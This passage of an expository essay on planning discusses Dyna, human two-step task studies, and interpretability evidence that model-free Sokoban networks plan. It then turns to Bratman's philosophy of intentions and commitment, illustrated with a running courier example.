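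Some researchers reserve "planning" for the kind of search the chess program does. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) follows Moerland and others in using the word for methods that simulate from the current state and discard the solution after use. Under this definition, a method that uses an environment model to build a lasting policy combines planning with learning.

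Sutton's Dyna, published in 1991, plans in the background. A simple version repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest stored value but occasionally a random one.
2. It observes the reward and the new state, and updates the action's value by Q-learning.
3. It records in its environment model that this action, in this state, led to this reward and this new state.
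4. It picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the recorded result, and updates the action's value as if it had just taken the action again.
5. It repeats step 4 a set number of times, then returns to step 1.

Without its last three steps, Dyna would be an ordinary model-free method. It uses the same rule to learn from real events and to plan with simulated ones.

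If the courier used Dyna, the environment model would record the £1 tip. One simulated delivery at the bakery would lower the value of handing over a parcel there from 2.5 to 1.75. A simulated trip north would then lower the north road's value from 4 to 2.875, below the south road's 3. At the depot the next morning, the courier would go south without looking ahead, and would seem to an observer to have done what the model-based courier did.

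Background planning can greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs. In a simulated maze with 47 positions, an agent without simulated steps needed about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. An agent with five simulated steps for each real one needed about five runs, and one with 50 needed about three. The agent without simulated steps was slow because knowledge of the reward spread back from the exit by only one position per run.

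Planning can also make an agent's mistakes worse if its environment model is wrong. In another maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the Dyna agent never found it. Its environment model had no shortcut, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to look for one. A modified version found the shortcut because it gave the agent a small simulated bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time.

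### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to distinguish model-based from model-free choices in people. Seventeen people did 201 trials each. They began each trial by choosing between two symbols. One symbol led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and the other symbol did the reverse. On the coloured screen they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

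Suppose symbol A usually leads to the pink screen and symbol B to the blue one. Someone chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue screen, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a win followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes less likely to choose A, because the win came on the blue screen and B leads there more often.

Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect was clear in 14 of the 17 participants. In ten people, the effect also depended on whether the first choice had led to its usual screen, as expected of a model-based learner. When the researchers fitted a formula that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

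Later work showed that these signs can mislead in both directions. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that some model-free strategies can look model-based. For example, people might learn from practice to choose B after any win on the blue screen, without predicting where B leads. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) adds that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free learner produce the supposedly model-based pattern.

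A model-based learner who misunderstands the task can also look partly model-free, as Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) showed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. Someone who wrongly believes that symbol A itself brings luck will return to A after any win, even when planning carefully with that belief. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the two researchers recall that they began to suspect misunderstandings when their participants' choices fitted neither theory. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story, in one version about musicians who travel by magic carpet and play for genies. People who heard the story made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of model-free learning.

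The story did not settle the dispute, because when 59 people at a university in Madrid did the task with the same story, their choices again showed a mixture. Excluding those who failed a question about the rules made little difference.

Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, tested more directly whether people can ignore a reward they know is uninformative. In one experiment, 504 people chose between coloured items that appeared on the left or right at random. The researchers told participants that the side did not matter and made them pass a quiz before starting. Still, when the next trial offered two different colours, participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side after a win than after a loss. The researchers found a similar effect when they reanalysed two-step data from 50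 people who had heard a story. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain these results, so some learning from reward does seem to be automatic. But attraction to one side of the screen differs from attraction to the first symbol, so the finding does not confirm the original 61% estimate.

It is also unclear how well the task detects planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports that a version of the task gave no evidence of model-based planning even in healthy people. Even a genuine model-based pattern does not show when the planning took place. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate outcomes when they choose, when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials. Someone who did all the simulating while resting would resemble the courier who uses Dyna.

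### Cutting branches and searching deeper

Unlike two-step problems, many real decisions offer too many possible sequences of actions for anyone to examine them all. People keep the search manageable partly by pruning, which means ignoring whole branches of possibilities. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which people moved through a network by making a series of two-way choices, gaining or losing points with each move. The best route sometimes began with a large loss that led to larger gains. People considered several branches but tended to drop those that started badly. For example, a route that loses 70 points and then gains 140 is 70 points better than one that loses 20 and then gains 20, but someone who stops considering the first route at its initial loss won't discover this.

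Chess programs prune too. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, stopped examining a move once it found a reply that proved the move worse than one it had already considered. This saved work without changing the result of the search. The people in the experiments dropped branches without such proof, so they sometimes missed the best route.

Another way to save effort is to simulate a few steps and then use stored values to estimate the rest. According to the "plan until habit" theory, people do this, and the theory can explain why they plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure. If the theory is right, a single decision can be partly model-based and partly model-free, and sorting people's choices into the two kinds would be a mistake.

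Researchers have studied longer searches with a version of four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers model people's moves with a program that scores a position by its patterns, such as an unfinished row, and keeps extending the line of play that looks best for both sides. It prunes branches with low scores and overlooks some patterns at random so that it makes human-like mistakes. When the researchers fit the program to individual players, it searches deeper and overlooks fewer patterns for experts than for novices. In the 2025 study, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, searched less deeply and overlooked more patterns.

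The researchers infer this depth from the moves rather than observing it, so the result depends on whether the program works roughly as people do. In chess, Adriaan de Groot found no difference between stronger and weaker players when they thought aloud, but stronger players remembered positions better, which suggested that they won by recognising patterns. Later experiments gave players less time or had them count backwards while they played. This harmed experts more than novices, which suggests that experts do rely more on search. A study of 12.5 million online games measured how long players thought instead of inferring how deeply they searched. Players, especially stronger ones, took longer in positions where a computer found a better move by searching deeper.

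### Replaying stored experience

Many programs that researchers call model-free keep a store of past experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In a method called experience replay, they pick experiences from the store at random and use them to update their values again. This closely resembles step 4 of Dyna. If each action always has the same result in a given state, Dyna's environment model and the store contain the same information and can produce the same updates.

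Dyna and replay can differ when something changes. Suppose the courier's store contains ten £4 tips from the bakery and one £1 tip. Dyna, as described above, keeps only the latest result and predicts £1. Replay draws on all eleven tips, which average about £3.73, so the courier keeps driving north. If nothing else changes, the average will fall below the café's £3 only when the store contains six £1 tips.

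This doesn't rule out the store being an environment model. If tips varied at random, an average over eleven visits would predict the next tip better than the latest tip would. Dyna can look up what a particular action would lead to, while the store is sampled at random. That is a stronger reason to treat them differently, but adding an index to the store would remove the difference, and Dyna chooses what to look up at random anyway.

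Sutton and Barto's definition sets no minimum complexity for an environment model, so it gives no firm reason to exclude replay. The psychologists' definition excludes replay that does not lead directly to a decision, but it also excludes Dyna's background planning.

Brains also replay experience. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally respond to particular places fire in sequences that trace the possible paths ahead. These sequences often match the route the rat then takes, which suggests planning. But replay may also help preserve memories, so observing a sequence is not enough to determine its function. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* describes a variant of the two-step task designed to study both functions.

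### Stored predictions without step-by-step simulation

The successor representation is a table of long-range predictions. For each state s, the agent stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each state s′ in the future, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The courier expects the north road to lead to one visit to the bakery and none to the café. The road's value is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4 before the bad tip, and 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1 afterwards. The courier goes south the next morning without imagining the drive or having to make more trips to the bakery first.

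A changed road causes more trouble. If the courier hears that the north road now leads to the café, the table still predicts the bakery until new trips correct it, whereas a courier who simulates each step only has to update where that road leads. The stored predictions also depend on where the courier has usually gone. If the courier knows of a side road to a florist but has never taken it, the table predicts no visits to the florist, so even a huge tip there would not change the courier's choice of route.

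In a task by Momennejad and colleagues, described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people first learn where two starting points lead. Then either the rewards or the connections change, and people say which starting point they now prefer. Someone who relies only on stored long-range predictions should cope well with new rewards but badly with new connections, whereas someone who simulates each step should cope with both.

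Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a continuum from simulating one transition at a time to using the successor representation. In between, a person might treat "drive into town" as a single step. This is a sensible description of human planning, since the man with the errands could see that his groceries would rot without imagining every street. But it is doubtful that using the successor representation counts as simulating possible courses of action, because it predicts only what follows from the agent's usual behaviour. An agent that adapts at once to a new reward must know something about where its actions lead, but adapting at once to a new connection is better evidence that it works through the steps.

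## Agents trained without an environment model that appear to plan

Some large neural networks trained without an environment model behave as if they look ahead. If planning means computing with an environment model, these networks would not be expected to plan, because they learned from reward and were never given or explicitly taught such a model. The model-free courier can't plan in this sense, since it stores only one value for each of two roads and has nowhere to keep a route, but a large network can store far more.

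Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, considered a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. A definition of planning that requires explicit look-ahead would exclude this network, even if it showed the same foresight as the program. They judged planning by an agent's behaviour instead, and tested this approach on several puzzles, chiefly Sokoban.

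### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner without a target stays there, so the level is lost and replanning cannot help. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target can also block a corridor that another box needs. The puzzle is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels and tested the agent on separate ones, so it could not succeed by memorising solutions.

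Their network takes a picture of the board and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward. Training adjusts it to earn more reward but never requires it to predict the next board. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network carries its internal state over from one move to the next. That state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square, and the network updates each square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares.

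Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural marks of planning. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

The network did well on all three. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to run forward simulations. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, it solved 6.5% fewer of the new levels than of the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5% for a smaller version. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers made the network wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, and it then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

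These marks are useful but don't establish planning. The rule "put everything on the table, then build" also works on arrangements nobody has tried, and it requires no looking ahead. Extra time would help any calculation done in stages, such as adding a long column of figures. A network with no memory between moves solved 96% of the new levels.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They do not require the predictions to come from an explicit environment model.

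They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so nobody can read them directly from the board.

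The researchers trained probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Each had just 160 adjustable weights, so they were unlikely to have computed the routes themselves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most of the arrows formed paths connecting particular boxes to particular targets, though some plans had a missing or wrong arrow.

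To see how these plans form, the researchers kept the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over these ticks. In the examples they drew, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. Several short searches have far fewer sequences to cover than one long search, as with the General Problem Solver's outlines.

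The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating its plans. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the central target. That route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the network's internal activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this in 200 levels where the two routes were for the agent and 200 where they were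 for a box, and compared the results with those from adding random patterns of similar strength.

| Success rate when changing | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes from examples in levels designed to make the plans easy to see. The study also links the plans to one of the behavioural marks. Early in training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could detect its plans well.

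### How the network extends and abandons routes

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network at about the same time, using harder levels. Their probe could predict the direction of box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy. When they changed the stored direction for a box, the box went the new way 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, they could redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions. The changes tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck. This might mean the network detects such consequences, but the researchers changed the plan at only one square, so the rest of the original plan may have prevailed.

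The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and making the agent wait six steps before moving eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The circles seem to give the agent time to compute. In levels that it could solve only with extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

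*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the mechanism. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of these hold future moves. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier computation reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

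The connections between channels build the routes. If a box is due to move right from one square, they raise the number for "right" on the next square, where the push would put the box. Other connections extend routes backward from the targets, and weaker ones add turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing. The same connections then spread the negative numbers back along the route, so a route that leads to a dead end fades and another can replace it. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections that cause this suppression left both active.

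Two further checks support this account. Strengthening the connections by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the same kinds of connection in four other separately trained networks.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied Bush's probes to related networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network began with a more complete plan, but the two-layer one caught up over the next few moves and scored almost as well. So a network can apparently spread its planning over several moves.

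Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the 2025 results. The teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best on the probing results and missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. This modestly supports the probing results, since the original paper may have been in the training data of the models behind the research agents.

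### Three readings of the evidence

The network may have learned an environment model without anyone teaching it one, in which case planning still means computing with an environment model. It may plan without an environment model, in which case that definition is too narrow. Or it may have learned rules that produce behavior that only looks like planning.

The best evidence that the network learned an environment model is the set of connections that extend a route to the next square. They capture where a push takes a box, and obstacles prevent them from adding impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model, meaning a model of how actions change the state. Bush and colleagues also report that the network formed new routes in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. This resembles adapting to a new connection in the environment, which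 is a good sign that an agent is working through the steps. But the new wall is visible on the board, and the network had trained on many different wall layouts. Changing the rules of movement, for example by making boxes slide two squares, would be a harder test.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe.

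*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that store values for actions, as in Q-learning. Suppose such an agent's only goal is the exit of a maze. Two squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so it may be impossible to tell from the agent's values which square an action leads to. Training the agent on more goals can make the squares distinguishable, because they will be at different distances from other places. In an experiment with a simulated arm, four goals were enough to recover an accurate environment model from the agent's values. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

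These results show that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it to choose actions. Letcher and colleagues needed a separate program to extract the environment model. Their theorem also doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban network, which learned probabilities for moves and a value for the whole position. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, but if every policy counted, the definition would no longer distinguish planning from habit. The Sokoban connections are better evidence of planning because the network uses them to work out a route before acting.

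The view that the Sokoban network plans without an environment model depends on a narrower sense of "environment model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the designers of systems built to be model-based decide where the environment model is and how the system learns it. The Sokoban network has no such separate part. A definition of planning that required one would be too narrow, and Bush and colleagues drop that requirement. But they still require an agent to predict the consequences of its actions, and under Sutton and Barto's broad definition, whatever it uses to do so is an environment model. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues refer to the network's "implicit learned environment model".

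Some evidence suggests that the network only follows rules. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. They found no stored value for each plan, and the levels where A* had to examine more positions were not the ones where extra time helped the network most. When they adapted the network to larger boards, it solved long zig-zag corridors up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however much extra time it had. The 2025 study found competing routes active at the same time, but the network does not appear to compare their lengths. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

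Still, these rules do much more than those of Pengi, the penguin program, which reacts to the screen without listing its later moves. The Sokoban network stores moves long before it makes them, and changing the stored moves changes its behavior. Building a route by simple rules can still be planning, since A* also repeats a few simple steps many times. The evidence best fits the view that the network plans using a partial environment model it has learned. The network meets Sutton and Barto's definition if its connections count as an environment model, but it is doubtful that it meets the psychologists' definition, which requires choosing the action with the highest expected value.

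It is less clear how far this extends beyond puzzles like Sokoban. The network's internal grid matches the board, which suits a plan that assigns directions to squares. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with an unstructured memory, the network solved only 74% of new levels. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design on 31 tasks, including some without a view of the board from above. Running the same network layers more times improved performance on most tasks, and agents trained on short tasks coped better with longer ones. They also prove that for some problems, an agent with too little computation can match the best policy on its training tasks and still fail on longer ones. They suggest that such agents learn shortcuts instead of the correct method. These results concern behaviour, so they do not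 show whether the agents form plans like those in the Sokoban network.

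## Bratman's account of plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) bases a theory of planning on the way people often decide what to do long before they act, tell others about it and then stop thinking about it. In this theory, having a plan means being committed to a course of action, and much of planning consists of working out what the commitment requires. The Sokoban network, by contrast, can revise its stored route before every move without inconveniencing anyone.

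### Two reasons to decide in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks, "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" One reason is that thinking takes time, and there may be little of it when the moment comes. A courier who chooses between two routes the evening before can rely on that choice in heavy traffic, when comparing them would be difficult.

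The other reason is coordination, both with other people and with oneself. If the courier has settled on taking the bridge, the customer can arrange to be at home, and the courier can promise a second delivery nearby half an hour later. The first reason would not apply to a courier who could think infinitely fast, but the second still might, because the customer has to know in advance what the courier will do.

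### How an intention differs from a desire

Many philosophers have tried to explain intending as a combination of wanting and believing. On this approach, a person who raises an arm intending to hail a cab wants a cab, believes that raising an arm will get one, and raises it because of that desire and belief. Bratman thinks this account overlooks what intentions about the future do.

People can settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, which Bratman mentions in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) as one sign that plans are something more than desires and beliefs. If the bridge and the ring road took the same time, the courier's desires and beliefs about the roads would favour neither. The courier could still decide on the bridge and tell the customer so. Something in the courier's mind would then have changed, though some of Bratman's critics would say it is only a new belief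 about which way the van will go.

Bratman calls his desire to play basketball "merely a potential influencer" of what he does that afternoon, since it has to compete with his other desires (quoted in teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues, 2017). Once he intends to play, he can stop weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes he will normally just go. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016), Makowski finds three features of intentions in Bratman's 1987 book: intentions control conduct when the time comes, resist reconsideration until then, and serve as a starting point for further reasoning.

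Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. Someone who knows there is only time today to play basketball or finish a paper can rationally want to do both, but can't rationally intend to do both.

Bratman uses this requirement to separate intending from trying. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and the player knows the games are linked so that hitting both is impossible. Aiming at both is still sensible, because it raises the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits the first target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, the player must also have intended to hit the second, having aimed at it in the same way. The two intentions would be inconsistent, yet the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that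 someone can aim skilfully at a goal and reach it intentionally without having had an intention, in his sense, to reach it.

### From a partial plan to a route

Most plans are partial when people adopt them. Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening, which leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider it further. He considers only a cab and a bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

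The courier's case works the same way. Suppose the courier decides on Monday evening to take the parcel over the bridge on Tuesday, leaving at 9:00, and tells the customer to expect it at 9:10. The van is almost out of fuel, so the decision creates the problem of where and when to fill up. The cheapest petrol station is on the ring road, but nobody can stop there and also reach the customer over the bridge by 9:10. The courier can still use the station next to the depot, either on Monday evening or early on Tuesday, and chooses between those times on price and convenience.

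Two norms apply here. Means-end coherence makes the fuel a problem, because the courier can't carry out the plan without it. Consistency rules out the ring-road station, acting as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility" on options. Consistency in his strong sense requires that the courier could carry out all their plans together if their beliefs were true. Someone who plans to cross a bridge while believing it is shut breaks this rule, even if the plan fits with all their other plans.

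A plan can be coherent before every detail is settled. The courier needs to have filled in only as much as he or she believes the plan requires at that point. On Monday evening, the courier can leave open where to park the van, but needs to have planned for fuel if the station closes at eight and won't reopen before nine the next morning.

Filtering out options saves thought, but it can exclude a good one. A courier who never considered the station on the ring road might not find out that its fuel was half the price. People could avoid this mistake if they were free to reopen a plan at any time, but the plan would then lose most of its use.

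### When to think again

An intention must therefore be stable but not irrevocable. Bratman distinguishes three kinds of news that a person might receive after forming one. If the courier learns that the bridge is shut all day, they have to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do. If the courier learns that workmen have just resurfaced the bridge, they normally have no need to reconsider. The third, difficult kind falls between these. Bratman's example is arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money. For the courier, it might be a report of slow traffic.

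The trip takes 10 minutes by the bridge and 25 by the ring road. A delay of *d* minutes makes the bridge trip 10 + *d* minutes long, so switching to the ring road saves *d* − 15 minutes. If working out the day again, including a call to the customer, would take five minutes, doing so saves time overall only if *d* is above 20.

| Delay on the bridge | Result of reconsidering | Is reconsidering worth it? |
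|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | The courier keeps to the bridge | No |
| 15 to 20 minutes | The courier switches, but saves less than five minutes | No |
| Over 20 minutes | The courier switches and saves more than five minutes | Yes |

The middle row matters most to Bratman. A courier choosing afresh with full information would take the ring road, but one who has already settled on the bridge does better not to reconsider. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. If an intention were only that, someone who learned that it was out of date would have no reason to stick to it.

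The calculation is poor advice because, to find out which row applies, the courier would have to do the thinking that the intention was supposed to save. Bratman accepts this, and says that people mostly rely on habits, such as ignoring traffic reports of delays under 20 minutes. Such a habit is reasonable if, in the long run, it does enough to help people get what they want. Part of its value is social, since you will be readier to arrange lunch with me if you know that I rarely back out.

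Acting on a plan can also strengthen the case for continuing with it. Makowski lists this "snowball effect" among the reasons Bratman later gave for the stability of plans. At the depot, the bridge route is 15 minutes quicker than the ring road. Once the van reaches the open bridge, continuing is 25 minutes quicker, because it would take five more minutes and turning back would take 30.

Judging habits by their long-run results raises a problem that moral philosophers also face when they judge rules that way. Suppose ignoring all traffic reports is a good habit because most of them exaggerate. One morning the courier can see from the depot that the queue for the bridge reaches the gate. Joining it out of loyalty to a habit meant to save time would be absurd. Bratman replies that a person has to reconsider when doing so would obviously help, unless there is some reason to distrust their judgement,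 so the habits apply only in unclear cases.

Edward McClennen thinks Bratman should go further, and argues from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that will make you ill but not kill you. In McClennen's version, a machine also checks whether you are able to carry out the intention. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. McClennen recommends a policy of sticking to such intentions, because people with this policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, since in the afternoon drinking is obviously silly. But he suggests that McClennen's approach may suit engineers designing a planning machine. They can choose whichever policy works best overall, and they don't have to justify each action to themselves, as the person deciding whether to drink does.

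Makowski objects that Bratman says too little about plans that people drop without reconsidering them, which happens often in unstable surroundings. He proposes a further norm, "plasticity", which requires a plan to be flexible enough for the environment where the agent has to carry it out. The addition is reasonable for a courier in a city where roads close every day. It also makes stability harder for an observer to assess, because someone who abandons a plan may be fickle or may be responding well to a changing environment.

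### Whether deciding can create a reason

Suppose the courier had no good reason to prefer the bridge and chose it on a whim. If the decision itself gave the courier a reason to take the bridge, people could create reasons for doing anything just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it implausible.

Bratman replies that intentions supply "framework reasons". The decision to take the bridge affects which questions the courier has to answer and which options are open, but it doesn't add weight to the bridge when the courier compares it with the ring road. The decision's authority comes from the benefits of planning in general. Means-end coherence forbids keeping an end while refusing the means, so the courier can also satisfy it by giving up the delivery instead of buying fuel. The norm therefore doesn't imply that a foolish end is worth pursuing.

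This answers the crude form of the objection. But ruling out an option can have the same effect on what the courier does as a strong reason against it, and the general benefits of planning don't explain why the courier should stick to a plan when doing so brings no benefit.

### Whether the norms are really about belief

A second group of critics accepts the norms but thinks they are norms of belief. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something generally think they will do it, which is why saying that one plans to retire by winning the lottery sounds like a joke. Suppose the courier intends to deliver the parcel, knows this will take fuel, and has no intention of getting any. The courier then seems to believe that the delivery will happen, that it can't happen without fuel, and that there will be no fuel. On this view, the courier's mistake is holding inconsistent beliefs.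 J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have also tried to derive norms of intention from norms of belief.

In a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, Millgram describes Bratman's answer, which is that people can be wrong about their own intentions. If the courier mistakenly thinks that he or she intends to fill up on the way, the courier's beliefs fit together, but the intentions are still incoherent. This is a good reply to anyone who regards an intention and the accompanying belief as separate. It is harder to use against someone who says that intending to get fuel simply is a kind of belief that one will, because the courier does have a belief like that.

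Velleman also argues that a plan can't coordinate anything unless the planner believes it will succeed. In *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020), Alonso gives the example of someone who intends to spend a weekend in Chicago and so can arrange to see a basketball game on Saturday and meet a friend for lunch on Sunday. If the traveller has no opinion about whether the trip will happen, it is hard to see why the friend should plan on it. Bratman, however, thinks people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed, as when someone sets out on a difficult rescue.

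Alfred Mele defends Bratman's side with a basketball team that is four points behind with three seconds left. The players doubt that their plan for this situation will work, but it still guides what each of them does. One player forms a further intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game. Alonso finds serious difficulties in this defence. The interview can go ahead whether or not the plan works, whereas the traveller can't have lunch in Chicago without getting there. Alonso proposes instead that the traveller relies on being in Chicago, and that one can rely on something without believing it. This would let Bratman keep the rescue case and still explain how the traveller can plan lunch. It also fits the courier, who tells the customer 9:10 while knowing that the bridge is shut on 30% of days.

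### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

The most sceptical critics deny that coherence matters in itself. Bratman, in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), traces the challenge to a 1991 paper by Hugh McCann and to later work by Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny. Suppose the parcel contains medicine. The customer's need is a reason to deliver it, and therefore a reason to get fuel. If the parcel contains junk that nobody wants, the courier has no reason to deliver it or to get fuel. In both cases the value of the delivery determines what the courier has reason to do, and a separate duty to be coherent seems to add nothing.

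Bratman's early answer was that people with limited time do better overall if they follow the norms. That doesn't explain what is wrong with ignoring them once, when nothing of value is at stake. His later answer appeals to self-governance, which means running one's own life. If the courier insists on delivering the parcel but refuses to get fuel, it is unclear where the courier stands on the delivery. People who have no stand on a question aren't governing themselves on it, so someone who cares about self-governance has a reason to be coherent on each occasion, even if the parcel is worthless.

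In a series of lectures, *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), Bratman distinguishes self-governance at a moment from self-governance over time. The first supports consistency and coherence, and the second supports stability. For example, a courier who changed routes at every junction might have a clear stand at each one but would not be directing the morning as a whole. According to *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the aim of governing oneself over time is entrenched in people like us but contingent, so other agents could lack it.

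Millgram doubts that the aim is as common as Bratman's argument requires. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long for uncontrollable passions or sudden events to sweep them away. People have children, which makes planning difficult, and use mobile phones to rearrange their day almost by the minute. Millgram also points out that justifying coherence as a means to self-governance assumes that we should take the means to our ends, which is what the sceptics deny.

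His best example is a battalion commander who acts on orders. The commander isn't self-governing in the relevant way, but is just as much at fault as a self-governing agent for failing to arrange the necessary means. The two failures look alike, so they should have the same explanation. Millgram prefers to read Bratman as saying that a planning agent has to be coherent before there is any fact about what that agent has decided. This reading avoids the circle and could also cover the commander. Bratman is wary of such arguments because he thinks something can be an agent without being a planning agent, but Millgram's version applies only to agents that plan.

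### The critique from reinforcement learning

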